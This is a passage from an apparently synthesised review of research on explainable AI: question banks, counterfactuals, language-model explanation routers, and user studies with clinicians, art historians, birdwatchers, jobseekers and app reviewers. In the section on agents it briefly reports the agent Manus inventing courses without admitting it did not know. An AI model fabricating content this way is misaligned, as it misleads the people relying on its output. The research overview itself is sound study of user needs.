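- choose the most practical next step
- decide whether a patient needs more of their time
- judge whether a particular prediction is reliable
- feel more confident about using the system

Participants asked *Why* for any of the first four reasons, so the category alone did not show what an answer had to achieve.

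In the third step, finding techniques, designers and engineers met several times to go through the guide. For *Why*, they chose a chart of the patient's main risk factors, and reused code from an earlier project instead of LIME or SHAP. For *How to be that*, they chose CEM. For *Data*, they planned a panel showing the training data's source, size and demographics, and the common types of data it lacked.

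*Performance* was the weakest match. The engineers doubted that general statements about where the model failed would be reliable, so the team decided to show how uncertain each prediction was. A clinician who asked which patients the system handled badly would get a confidence level for one patient. Designers in the earlier interviews had complained that users couldn't act on such figures. The neural network, already selected for its accuracy, also limited the team's choices. A project at an earlier stage could have considered a simpler model that people can read directly.

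**Step 4: design, check and revise.** The first display for *How to be that* showed CEM's output directly, listing the features whose change would most reduce the predicted risk and the size of each reduction. The features included a visit to the emergency department and mood disorders. Nobody can undo a past visit, and the display included no advice on what to do about a mood disorder. CEM had not accounted for whether anyone could change a feature or what the change would require. The team found this fault when it checked the display against the requirement for a practical next step. One participant had already warned in the interviews, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July".

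To fix this, engineers added constraints so that CEM would stop proposing features the team considered unchangeable. The team then took the features CEM proposed most often and, with help from medical experts, linked them to actions staff could take. "Pneumonia risk" led to information about the vaccine and a way to order it, and "smoking" led to programmes for quitting.

The designers later showed the system to the same participants and passed their comments to the engineers. Liao, Pribić and colleagues did not publish the final system or the last round of user research because the company treated them as proprietary. The case shows that a team can follow the method as far as a detailed prototype, but it provides no evidence that the explanations helped staff make better decisions or kept any patient out of hospital.

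Other teams may also find the process harder, since this one included several XAI researchers and could interview the system's intended users. Liao, Pribić and colleagues suggest that teams who cannot interview users go through the bank and work out which questions users would probably ask, but this brings back the main weakness of the original interviews. A second trial, on crime analytics, had completed only the first half of the process when they wrote. Its users set up their own models and also asked questions about the setup, so the team needed new categories.

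### Changes a person can make

The answers to the loan applicant have the same fault as the hospital's first display. In the formula's own units, the smallest change that would get her the loan is one fewer missed payment, but she cannot undo a missed payment. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for generating counterfactuals, prevents this by treating historical records as fixed and letting other features change only within a set range or in one direction. For example, a person's level of education can rise but not fall. Under such limits, the loan applicant's counterfactuals could change her income and her time in the job, but would not erase the missed payment.

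A change that is possible in general may still be out of reach for the refused applicant. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) used a series of scenarios to find the limits of what 41 participants would accept for features such as income and credit score. It proposes that applicants state their own limits before the search begins. If the refused applicant doesn't expect to earn more than 4,000, she could still get the loan by earning 4,000 and staying one more year in the job, which would give her 8 − 3 + 3 = 8. Neither change would be enough alone, so a list of single changes would not include this option.

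A counterfactual also doesn't tell people how to make the change. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites this criticism, along with the claim that good advice requires causal reasoning. In the loan example, the applicant could raise her income to 4,500 by moving to another employer, but her years in the job would then drop to zero and her score would be 9 − 3 + 0 = 6, too low for the loan. In a new job she would need 5,500. The original answer was correct about the formula if nothing else changed, but it was bad advice for someone who could earn more only by changing jobs.

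Such mistakes can cancel out the benefit of choosing the right category. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reviews studies in which people generally see counterfactuals as more actionable than feature importance, especially after a bad result. But a counterfactual that doesn't fit a person's needs may be worse than a feature-based explanation.

### Leaving the match to a language model

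The hospital team needed several meetings of specialists to match four categories. Many systems leave the job to the user, who sees a menu of explanations and has to know which one to open. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, describe this as a flaw in the interface. They write ω for a user's uncertainty, which consists of the case, the model's output and whatever the user doesn't understand about it. *E\**(ω) is the set of available techniques that would resolve that uncertainty. The selection problem occurs when the chosen technique *ê* falls outside the set:

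$$\hat e\notin E^*(\omega)$$

As a remedy, they propose a language model that takes a question in ordinary words, identifies its type using a list such as the question bank, and passes it to a suitable technique. They sketch a version for medical imaging but do not test it. They also leave it to later studies to test whether users really choose badly.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system along these lines in *SimXAI*. They turned the bank into 11 functions. One returns the prediction, and the other ten answer explanatory questions such as *Why not* and *What if*. A small language model reads the question and the conversation so far, picks a function, fills in the details and puts the result into words. It picked the right function for 86% of 462 separate questions.

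They then recruited 30 lay people to answer multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with the help of two chatbots: an older system called TalkToModel, and the same system with the new language model handling the conversation. Both drew on the same explanations, but participants got 92.1% of the answers right with the new version and 59.0% with the old one. They also needed about half as many turns for each correct answer with the new version.

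This is good evidence that non-experts can miss an explanation because they can't get to it. For example, the older chatbot sometimes lost track of what "it" referred to in a follow-up question. But the researchers wrote the test so that the explanations contained the answers, and there was no group without explanations. The scores therefore measure how well people could find information about the model, which is only part of understanding it. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues also stress that they did not check the explanations themselves, so their system can accurately pass on a misleading one.

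### Why a matched question is not enough

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, reviewed the literature on explanations that go wrong and sorted the failures by cause. Misleading and contradictory explanations come from the system. The other three types arise when a person receives an accurate explanation of an accurate prediction. The loan examples in this table are invented:

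| Failure | What goes wrong | The loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | The prediction is wrong, or the explanation misdescribes the model | She would have repaid, but the tidy arithmetic makes the refusal look sound |
| Contradictory | Pieces of explanation conflict | The missed payment matters most in one comparison and not at all in another |
| Mismatch | The explanation has the wrong form for this person | She asks how to get the loan and receives a chart of feature importance |
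| Counterintuitive | The content conflicts with what an expert knows | A loan officer knows that people in her trade change jobs often and repay anyway |
| Biased inference | The person draws a wrong conclusion from a sound explanation | She sees the missed payment at the top and decides that her income doesn't matter |

Choosing an explanation by question category mainly helps avoid giving people the wrong kind of explanation. Bove and colleagues cite a design workshop for a diagnosis tool in which many doctors said they would rather see alternative hypotheses than the feature importance the tool offered. But an explanation of the right kind can still be a poor match, because the category doesn't show how much detail someone needs or why they are asking. In the hospital project, a chart of risk factors might help a nurse who asked *Why* because they wanted to understand a patient more than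 a doctor who was deciding whether to believe the prediction.

The guide can also lead to contradictory explanations. It lists both LIME and SHAP under *Why*, and these can explain the same prediction differently even when both work as intended. Bove and colleagues warn that an organisation whose interests differ from the user's can exploit such disagreements by showing whichever explanation favours it. The applicant would have no way of knowing that another explanation existed.

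Counterintuitive explanations need more careful handling, because the expert may be right. The loan officer's surprise could point to a fault in the formula, and an explanation adjusted to match what the officer expects would hide it. Biased inferences are a greater danger for lay users. Bove and colleagues cite experiments in which having an explanation raised trust regardless of its quality. A well-matched answer might make this worse, since someone who gets a direct reply has less reason to look further.

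The typology comes from a literature review and does not include how common each failure is, so it can't be used to estimate how much it would help to match explanations to questions better. Vlases and Morrison cite it to support their selection problem, but counterintuitive explanations and biased inferences can also occur when the user has picked a suitable technique. Bove and colleagues recommend that developers first check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Developers can do this without users, and the value of every later test depends on it. The question-driven process does not include this check.

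## Watching people use AI systems: questions the bank missed

Matching explanations to questions also depends on having the right questions. The bank's questions came from algorithms and from designers, who seldom hear from users who are confused but carry on. To find these moments of confusion, researchers have watched people work with a system, interviewed regular users, read app reviews and had employees go through a program's steps on paper.

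### Art historians at an image search engine

Sipos and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested the bank directly on people using an AI system. In March and April 2022 they recruited 12 art historians, some more familiar with computational methods than others. Each spent about 25 minutes with imgs.ai, which searches museum collections for images that look alike. The system compares embeddings, which are compressed numerical descriptions of the pictures. Users can choose the kind of embedding and how the system measures the distance between embeddings.

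The participants looked for pictures for their own current research and thought aloud as they searched. The researchers did not prompt them to talk about explanations, so their questions arose from the search. This is the main advantage of observation over an interview, where people may come up with a question because the interviewer asked for one. The researchers also transcribed relevant on-screen actions that participants had not described.

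Three researchers then coded the transcripts independently in four rounds. They used the bank's 49 questions as labels, marked whatever fitted none of them as a "new question", and debated every label until they agreed. After they had dropped the questions that made sense only for imgs.ai, 11 new ones remained. The table rewords them slightly and adds examples for an image search:

| Category | New question | Example |
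|---|---|---|
| Interface (new) | What can I do with this system? | Can I upload my own pictures? |
| Interface (new) | What does this button or menu do? | Does this clear my selection? |
| How | How does this setting affect the system? | What difference does this embedding make? |
| What if | What would I get if I changed the setting? | Would another distance measure find other paintings? |
| Output | Where does this item come from? | Which museum has this painting? |
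| Output | What range of items can the system return? | Does it show only certain periods? |
| Output | How many items can it return? | How many pictures could come from this museum? |
| Output | Why did it show these items before I did anything? | Why are these pictures on the opening screen? |
| Others | How have updates changed the system? | What can it do now that it couldn't before? |
| Others | Does it learn from what I do? | Will the developers use my searches? |
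| Others | Who made this system, and who is responsible for it? | Whom do I contact about an error? |

In imgs.ai, questions about the interface are hard to separate from questions about the AI, because someone who doesn't know what the embedding menu does cannot understand why the results changed. Sipos and colleagues also moved the bank's question about the meaning of technical terms into the interface category, since users see such terms only when a designer has put them on the screen.

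The bank's questions about data cover where the training data came from and how much of it there was, but the art historians wanted to know the sources of the paintings in front of them. A scholar who wants to cite a picture has to know which museum it came from, regardless of what the model was trained on. The question about the opening screen arose because participants felt confused when the system did something without their input.

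Participants often asked who was behind the system, a question Sipos and colleagues connect with judging its reliability. They also wanted to know whether the developers would benefit from their searches or feed those searches back into the system. These questions concern people and institutions, as does the refused loan applicant's question about correcting the bank's record.

The researchers had trouble with some of the existing questions too. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" They found phrases such as "top rules" unclear, and "parameters" could mean the settings a developer fixes or the ones a user can change. Counts of individual questions are therefore less reliable than counts of whole categories, since the two questions they often confused both belong under *How*. Sipos and colleagues wrote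 definitions for all 60 questions and advise teams to agree on what each question means for their own system, but they had not tested whether outsiders could apply the definitions.

All 12 participants were domain experts, so lay users might ask other questions. The study also doesn't show whether answers would have been useful, because Sipos and colleagues recorded the art historians' questions but did not test whether answering them improved the searches.

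### Birdwatchers and their app

For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. They did not watch people use the app, but 19 of the 20 used it at least once a week and could describe when it worked and failed. The interviews took place in July and August 2022 and lasted about an hour each. They chose participants who ranged from beginning birders to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who built it. Seven knew little or nothing about AI, eight knew at least the basics, and five used, studied or worked with it daily.

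Participants completed a survey based on the bank's nine categories and a tenth on transparency. For nearly every question, most or all of them said they already had a good idea of the answer or were curious to know more. The interviews suggested less demand for explanation than the survey alone would. When asked how much effort they would make to find out, ten participants gave some version of one person's answer: "wouldn't go tremendously out of my way". Another said, "I don't want to ruin the mystique," and preferred not to know how the app worked.

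The exceptions were three people who developed AI systems and three who were unusually keen on birds. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a bias that may account for the survey answers. When researchers offer people an explanation, they tend to accept because doing so seems to have no downside.

Participants differed less when they talked about using the app, and all of them wanted information that would help them get better results from it. Six wanted to know what it could and couldn't do, and several had already tried to find out by playing it the sounds of other animals or imitating birds. Eight wanted to see how confident it was in each identification. A low score may be easier for birdwatchers to act on because they can look at the bird again, although the designers interviewed at IBM had thought such figures were of little use to lay users.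 Four wanted more detail in the output, such as which seconds of a recording contained which bird. Participants raised these needs before seeing any sample explanations.

Kim and colleagues then showed them four kinds of explanation for three of the app's real identifications. One identification was correct, one was a mistake an experienced birder might make, and one was a mistake no person would make. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they designed the explanations themselves.

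| Form | What participants saw | What they liked | What they criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Red areas over the parts of the photo that mattered | Quick to take in; helped some see how the app went wrong | Too coarse; it often just highlighted the bird |
| Similar examples | Training photos that resembled the user's photo | Easy to understand and compare | No indication of which features counted |
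| Concepts | A list such as "long beak", with a number for each item | Close to the way birders teach one another | Vague terms and puzzling numbers |
| Prototypes | Boxes around parts of the bird, each matched to a part in a training photo | Visual, specific and close to birders' own reasoning | Cluttered; some boxes marked the feet, which rarely distinguish species |

Fourteen participants named the prototypes as a favourite. Some people with little AI knowledge found the concept scores overwhelming, while some specialists wanted more figures.

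Fourteen participants hoped the explanations would help them learn to identify birds without the app, seven wanted to judge when to trust it, and four wanted to learn how to take photos it could recognise. Three people, all with a strong AI background, wanted to give the developers better feedback.

These purposes can conflict. An explanation that reveals why the app made a mistake helps someone who wants to judge its reliability, but someone using the explanation to learn about birds may memorise the mistake. One participant thought that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would be "detrimental" to learners. Another feared that users would become more committed to the error and might even pass it back to the app as data.

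The preferences show only how useful participants thought the explanations would be. Participants judged mock-ups, which may not reflect how Merlin identifies birds, and nobody tested whether the explanations made them better at identifying birds or catching errors. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which explanations did help students tell birds apart, but the students chose between only two species.

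### Reviews, paper walkthroughs and silent confusion

Two studies from November 2026 looked for what people need explained in ordinary software. Their methods could also work for AI systems, but their results do not show what people ask about AI.

App reviews record needs that people express without a researcher present. In *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider (2026) used 4,495 English-language reviews to develop a taxonomy of these needs. They counted a remark as a need only if it revealed a gap in the user's knowledge. For example, "Please move Settings back" is a preference, while "I cannot tell where Settings went after the redesign" shows that the user lacks information.

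They found 3,298 needs in 2,185 of the reviews. In a third of those reviews, the need was implicit, shown only by signs such as confusion or surprise. Searching only for questions would have missed many of these. The sample was deliberately chosen to include many reviews with needs, so it cannot show how common such reviews are in app stores.

Obaidi and colleagues give each need four labels: whether it concerns an update or future plans, what kind of unexpected behaviour it involves (if any), whether it concerns a feature, and its subject. "Why was the offline mode removed after the latest update?" concerns an update and a changed feature, and its subject is the reason for a design decision. These labels help a company decide who should answer, while the bank's categories help a designer decide what form the answer should take.

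Reviews can reveal needs that develop over months, such as questions about a higher subscription price or a support team that never replies. A 25-minute session is unlikely to bring out many of these. But reviews come only from people who choose to write them, and an analyst cannot ask what a vague complaint meant. Using an early version of the labels, two raters agreed on all four for only 35 of 104 reviews. Three other raters later applied the revised version to a separate set of reviews. Their agreement on whether a need expressed confusion about a feature was still only 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Like the coders in the art historians' study, the raters found it hard to decide what people wanted to know.

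Companies can also look for explanation needs before they have a product to test. A use case table describes step by step what a user does and how the system responds. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, a preprint due for publication in 2027, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues asked 13 employees of a German company to read 12 such tables and note where they would need an explanation. Half the tables described Microsoft Teams, which the employees knew well, and half described Envilio, a tool for designing electrical grids that the company had recently introduced.

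The employees' notes contained 173 potential needs. The researchers judged 153 to be real needs and rejected the other 20, which included comments such as "very good". Envilio accounted for 105 of the 153 and Teams for 48, although the Teams tables had more steps. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this difference, but Envilio is also more specialised.

Each person produced about 12 needs in roughly 45 minutes. Burgath and colleagues compare this with an earlier study in which interviews produced about as many in 34 minutes but required an interviewer. An online survey in another study produced about two per person.

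Most of the needs concerned what the system did (67) or how to operate it (52), and only one concerned the user interface. In the art historians' study, the interface needed a new category. The difference probably comes from the method, because people reading a table don't see confusing buttons or menus. The researchers also explained the types of need to the employees beforehand and asked them to look for examples, so it is unclear how many of these needs would have come up at work. Burgath and colleagues plan to investigate this next.

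An older comparison of usability problems they cite suggests that reading and observation complement each other. Experts read use cases, while researchers watched people think aloud. Both groups found the same 24% of the problem types, only the experts found another 42%, and only the researchers found the remaining 34%. Some of the problems that only the experts found may be real ones the test missed, but others may never trouble a user.

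Software could also detect signs of confusion without anyone having to think aloud. In late 2024 Deters and colleagues surveyed 66 people about recent moments when they had needed an explanation and what they did then. For 99 needs about how to operate the software, participants described 82 recognisable actions, such as going back and forth between screens or abandoning a task. They described only one for 11 needs about privacy and security, and four for 15 needs about unfamiliar terms or the subject matter.

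These accounts are from memory and may be incomplete, but they suggest that people who wonder what will happen to their data often show no outward sign of it. The art historians voiced their questions about who would use their searches because they were thinking aloud, and a record of their clicks would probably not have shown these questions.

### Chatbots, code generators and agents

The original bank suits systems that take a fixed record, such as a loan application, and return a score or label. Users of generative AI write the input themselves, and the output may be an essay, a picture or a computer program. Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, examined how this affects people's questions. They held nine workshops with 43 software engineers, data scientists and researchers from a large technology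 company. Participants saw real output from code generators of the time and imagined what a fictional engineer who had just received such a tool would want to know.

Sun and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 categories. The largest, input, made up about 16% of all questions and covered what the system could accept and how to phrase a request to get good code. Four categories had not been prominent in the bank: input, control (ways to set preferences), limitations (what the tool could not do), and system requirements and impact (such as compatible software and energy use). Lim and Dey's list had included input and control, but the bank's makers dropped both.

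*Why* and *Why not* questions together ranked only seventh, although *Why* questions had ranked high in both the IBM interviews and the hospital project. An engineer can run the code and change the request, so knowing what to type may be more useful than knowing why a line appeared. Timing could also explain the low ranking, since Alex was new to the tool and the IBM designers had linked *Why* questions to surprising results. The workshops could not show what Alex would ask after a month.

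Because 40 of the 43 participants had worked with AI, these results provide little evidence about lay users. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues found that research on explaining language models still paid too little attention to the people receiving the explanations. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about what users want to know, but none offers a tested question bank for chatbots.

Studies of people using AI systems suggest that people want to know why a system did something. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solved problems together with an AI that made moves of its own. When researchers asked what they disliked about the AI, five participants brought up the lack of explanation. One suspected that it was choosing wrong moves on purpose. This is better evidence of a need than a survey that offers explanations as an option, because the researchers asked about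 dislikes in general.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, also give people reason to ask about the process. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed people using two agents, Operator and Manus. One participant was surprised that Manus made slides in HTML, the code behind web pages. Another felt left out when Operator used programming tools for the same task. Users can't easily oversee an agent when they don't know the tools it is using. A third participant noticed that Manus had invented courses and would have preferred it to admit that it didn't know. An explanation of how Manus invented them would not have met that need.

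Chatbots also raise questions about the provider's instructions. A system prompt is text that a provider gives a chatbot before the conversation starts, usually out of the user's sight. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) lists reasons why users might want to see it, such as checking for restrictions, an unsuitable persona or values that conflict with their own. It also lists reasons why they might not, such as preferring to judge a chatbot by using it. The bank's *How* category could include the system prompt, but none of its sample questions would lead a designer to consider it.

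People also ask older prediction systems new kinds of question once they can chat with them. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 61 people sent 1,946 messages to an assistant based on a language model that explained loan predictions. About 40% of the messages used questions the researchers had supplied. Others were greetings or requests for the assistant's own opinion, such as whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy. Someone who asks this wants a second judgement, which an explanation of the first prediction doesn't provide. Non-experts in *Conversational Explanations* often needed more basic help. They asked 87 questions about general concepts, such as what a deep learning model is.

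People's questions about self-driving cars also go beyond the model. The participants in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) wanted to contest behaviour they objected to, and the researchers conclude that explanations should cover the wider setting in which the car operates. The art historians similarly wanted to know about responsibility, although the two technologies have little in common.

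The bank's categories for data, performance, output, *How* and *Why* are therefore still relevant to generative AI, but a designer who relied on them alone would probably overlook users' questions about how to phrase a request, what they can control and what an agent is currently doing. Two newer proposals are meant to fill these gaps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the questions "Where should I intervene?" and "Can I undo this?" Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, proposes that agents explain their actions, their uncertainty and how they coordinate work, and that users choose when to see these explanations. Both are based on experts' reasoning about what users need, as much of the 2020 bank was, and still need to be tested with users.

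Reviews could provide such a test on a large scale. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) sorted more than a million reviews of 171 apps by topic and found tension between content moderation and creative freedom. But a review's topic does not show whether the reviewer wanted an explanation for a refusal or only wanted the app to produce the picture. To find out, researchers would have to identify the knowledge gaps in the reviews, as Obaidi and colleagues did for ordinary apps.

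Developers of robots and agents need to know before release what users are likely to ask. If nobody expected users to ask why a robot stopped in the hallway, the log may not contain the reason. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) describes a collection of user questions meant to help developers decide what a robot should record. A language model can then search the logs and write an answer.

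## Interviews with people affected by automated decisions

Unlike the art historians and birdwatchers, who could stop using their systems whenever they liked, jobseekers cannot opt out of a scoring program that their employment agency has bought. For *Information That Matters* (2024; journal version 2025), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed people in this position and professionals who would have to work with such systems. They used the interviews to extend the 2020 bank into the XAI Novice Question Bank, which is meant for people without AI training.

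### Thirty minutes of questions, then a vote

The researchers found their 24 participants through a Vienna employment agency and, in the same region, at an apartment complex where mostly retired people live. Participants were aged 25 to 89 and had little or no experience with AI. Twelve considered a system that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work. Six of these were job counsellors, and the other six were looking for work or had done so before. The remaining twelve considered a health wristband. They were two care workers, a doctor, and nine retired people and relatives.

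The employment system was a real one that a company developed for Austria's public employment service, the AMS, between 2015 and 2021. The service never used it, and privacy objections halted the project in 2021. The system used logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features included age, gender, citizenship, education, health and, for women only, caring duties. Counsellors would have seen a short-term and a long-term score when choosing support for a jobseeker, and could have overridden the system by giving a reason.

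The wristband tracks an older person's movements and raises an alarm after a fall. It also records how the wearer sleeps, moves and eats, so that a care organisation can keep watch from a distance.

Each participant imagined taking part in a small citizens' referendum on one of the systems and knew they would finish by writing "yes" or "no" on a ballot. Before voting, they had 30 minutes to ask whatever they wanted. They thought up their own questions for the first 15 minutes, then had a shortened copy of the 2020 question bank in front of them for the last 15. The lead researcher answered aloud from notes based on public information and tried not to convey an opinion. If the notes had no answer, the researcher asked why the participant wanted to know.

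The vote gave people a reason to ask, which the birdwatchers' survey had not.

All but one of the twelve people who considered the wristband, a care worker, voted for it. Five people voted for the employment system and six voted against it. One counsellor refused to vote because they were concerned about how the results might be used. Counsellors favoured the system by three to two, and jobseekers rejected it by four to two. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance.

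### The novice question bank

Participants asked 388 questions in all. Schmude and colleagues coded them with the 2020 bank's questions where these fitted and wrote new ones where they didn't:

| Category | Questions asked | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| System context | 69 | Why someone wants to introduce the system, how they will introduce it, what will follow, how it was developed, whom it is for, who is responsible, whether using it is right |
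| System usage | 89 | How to operate it, how it will affect relations between people, how it fits into the organisation, how someone could misuse it, how it would handle a particular case, what it costs |
| Data | 43 | What data the developers trained it on, where the data came from, whether the data are correct, representative and safe |
| System specifications | 187 | Which features it considers and why, what it can do, what it puts out, how it learns, its overall logic and algorithm, its errors, limits and reliability, what a machine-learning concept means |

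The novice bank's table has 26 questions. Eleven come from the 2020 bank, all about data or specifications, so every question under context and usage is an addition. Two of the additions, how to operate the system and who is responsible for it, match questions that the art historians asked about image search. This match is good support for both questions, because the studies had different methods and very different participants.

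The counts for the seven parts of the context category add up to 78 instead of 69, perhaps because some questions counted under two headings. The totals also combine two groups of people who wanted to know different things. Of the 31 questions about operating the system, 30 were about the wristband, such as whether you can shower with it, and a good manual would answer most of them. Of the 31 questions about features, 28 were about the employment system, as were 13 of the 14 about relations between people. One counsellor said that some jobseekers open up only in the third or fourth conversation, and wanted to know that such conversations would still be possible.

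A team building a third system therefore can't use these totals to set its own priorities. If both systems had been wearable devices, features would hardly have appeared on the list.

Another 28 questions were about how the system would fit into the organisation, including who could see the data and how to correct an error. Only two were about misuse, one involving welfare fraud and the other the police. Nine were ethical questions, such as whether anyone can sort human beings by a few variables. The researcher had no information to offer on these, since people have to judge them for themselves.

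### How the list shaped the questions

The largest category is one of those the 2020 question bank influenced most. Most questions about data, and many about specifications, came only after participants had seen the bank, and some participants read questions from it word for word. The published totals combine both halves of the session, so they don't show how many questions people would have asked without the bank.

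By a rough estimate, the question bank may have prompted up to 78 of the 187 specifications. All 7 questions about reliability came after people had seen the bank, as did 14 questions about the meaning of machine-learning concepts. People often asked these 14 because the bank's own terms, such as "algorithm", "biases" and "predictions", confused them. One jobseeker read the question about training data and could not understand "trained". Subtracting the kinds of question that Schmude and colleagues describe in detail leaves another 57, about output, learning, logic and the algorithm. People copied most of these from the bank.

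The figure of 187 is therefore poor evidence that non-experts care nearly three times as much about specifications as about context. But a question borrowed from a list can still express a real need. Participants said the bank was very useful because they had not considered these sides of the system before. Similarly, some of the IBM designers quickly found uses for *What if* once they saw the card.

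One way to tell whether participants needed an answer or had just taken the question from the list would be to check whether the answer changed anything. That isn't possible here, because participants rated their understanding and confidence only before the first half and after the vote. There was also no comparison group that kept asking questions for 30 minutes without the list, so some of the later questions might have occurred to people anyway.

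The wording suggests that questions taken from the bank differ from those people come up with themselves. One counsellor read from the bank, "What is the sample size of the training data?" A jobseeker said, "The sample size of the data, I assume, is large enough?" A number answers the counsellor's question but would be of little use to the jobseeker, who needs to know how much data would be enough for this purpose.

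Schmude and colleagues analyse such differences using three "stances" taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, you could say that an alarm clock buzzes because a circuit closed (the mechanical stance), because its makers built it to buzz at the set time (the design stance), or because its owner wants enough time before leaving for work (the intentional stance). Participants tended towards the design and intentional stances before they saw the question bank, which then drew them towards mechanical detail. Assigning a stance requires interpretation, and the researchers accept that many questions could fit more than one.

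The evidence is strongest for the questions that people thought of unaided. Most questions about features came in the first half of the interviews, yet they closely resembled those in the 2020 bank. People asked which features the system considers, how it weighs them and why it includes a particular one. They also raised errors and limits without help. These results support part of the original bank with evidence from non-experts, which the IBM interviews could not provide.

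The shortened bank also omitted the *Why*, *Why not*, *What if*, *How to be that* and *How to still be this* questions, because participants were deciding whether to introduce a system and had no individual results to ask about. The novice bank therefore lacks them too. Even so, six questions concerned how the system would handle a specific case, and several participants wanted to know how it would treat them. A team that replaced the 2020 bank with the novice bank would lose the questions that a refused loan applicant is likely to ask.

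### More confidence, but little change in understanding

Half an hour of tailored answers changed people's ratings of their own understanding surprisingly little. Of the 23 who gave a rating both before and after on a five-point scale, 13 gave the same rating, 4 a higher one and 6 a lower one. Most ratings were high to begin with, and only 4 of the 24 participants initially said they did not understand the system well. People gave very different reasons for their ratings. One counsellor could describe what the scores were for, while a retired participant mentioned watching television programmes about AI.

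A fall in perceived understanding could be a good sign. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth. An explanation can dispel that illusion. Schmude and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's perceived understanding fell even though their measured understanding rose, probably because they realized how much they didn't know.

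One of the six fits this account well. A counsellor who had been convinced by the employment system decided that it was a good idea but not ready, and voted no. The counsellor had clearly learned something about the system, and objected that it took no account of whether a jobseeker could stay in the same line of work or needed a new career. Another case is harder to judge. A jobseeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." The jobseeker may never have understood the system and only then noticed, or the answers may have been confusing.

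Participants weren't tested, so the study can't settle which explanation is right. Also, people who first rate themselves near the top of the scale have more room to fall than to rise. Schmude and colleagues suggest that future studies also ask, "How much knowledge did you gain about the system?" That would separate a feeling of having learned something from a feeling of understanding the whole system, but it would still be a self-rating.

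Nine people became more confident in the decision, but the increases did not correspond to changes in their understanding. Participants could say little about why. They gave the second rating after voting, and people may feel surer of a choice once they have made it. Half an hour with a knowledgeable person may also be reassuring, whatever that person says. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether the content of the answers caused the rise. Even if it did, greater confidence wouldn't be evidence of usefulness, because a voter can become more confident in a bad decision.

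### Not knowing what to ask, asking someone else, giving up

Schmude and colleagues describe three obstacles that kept people from understanding the systems, even with someone there to answer every question.

Several participants sensed that they were missing something but could not say what. The researchers call these gaps blind spots. Participants blamed not knowing enough mathematics, too little preparation or the pressure of the interview. A list of questions can help with some of this by showing what there is to ask. But the most common reason was uncertainty about how the system would behave in everyday use, and several people said they would have to see it working. People may express this need as a question, but an explanation will not fully meet it because no answer can fully replace a trial.

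Other participants wanted to know what someone else thought, such as their family, the job centre's staff or younger people who had grown up with computers. One jobseeker asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" The researcher did not answer, because the study required neutrality. The researchers call this reliance on other people's judgement outsourcing. It is often sensible, since nobody can check everything, but the result then depends on whether the other person is competent and acting in their interest. Schmude and colleagues propose explaining systems to groups who can discuss them, and working with the civil society organisations that already advise people on money or legal problems.

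Some participants gave up on understanding the system and said they would probably not care about it even if an organisation used it on them, because it didn't interest them or because they thought their opinion wouldn't count. One jobseeker felt that the system served the job agency's interests rather than their own. Political scientists call a similar lack of interest in the laws that shape people's lives "civic ignorance" and stress that it affects nearly everyone. Better educational material may help people who are bored, but it is less likely to help those who believe, perhaps correctly, that nothing will change.

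Matching explanations to questions can't remove these obstacles, because the participants who faced them had no question, wanted a judgement instead of information, or saw no point in asking.

### Risk and the deployer's motives

Participants also marked on a chart how risky and how beneficial they found the system, for themselves and for society. Their views of the wristband were favourable from the start and hardly changed. Views of the employment system covered every combination of high and low risk and benefit, and many changed a lot after the answers, in no consistent direction. One counsellor learned that the feature "regional labour market" also stood in for where a jobseeker lived, and called it "quite discriminatory". Another saw more benefit to society after the answers, because the state could save money and spend it elsewhere.

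People who saw high risks in a system tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who saw low risks tended to ask how it worked. Interviewees asked 18 questions about intention, most of them about the employment system. Some were practical, such as why the wristband used GPS. Others were about what society would gain from the algorithm or whether counsellors would have to perform better.

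The study can't show that perceived risk caused this difference. The two systems also differed in purpose and in how easy they were to picture, and the participant groups differed too. Participants already viewed the institution behind the employment system critically, and people may question the motives of an agency they distrust regardless of how risky they think its software is.

Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt (2024), in *Explainability as a Means for Transparency?*, provide a partial check, because they had the same people consider systems with different risks. In September and October 2021, they held three focus-group sessions with 26 people, half students and half employees. Most rated their knowledge of AI as middling or lower. Small groups spent 15 minutes discussing each of three invented apps, based on a screenshot and a short description. One app gave investment advice, one identified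 mushrooms, and one chose music to suit the user's voice and mood. A separate test had confirmed that people thought errors would matter much more in the investment and mushroom apps than in the music app.

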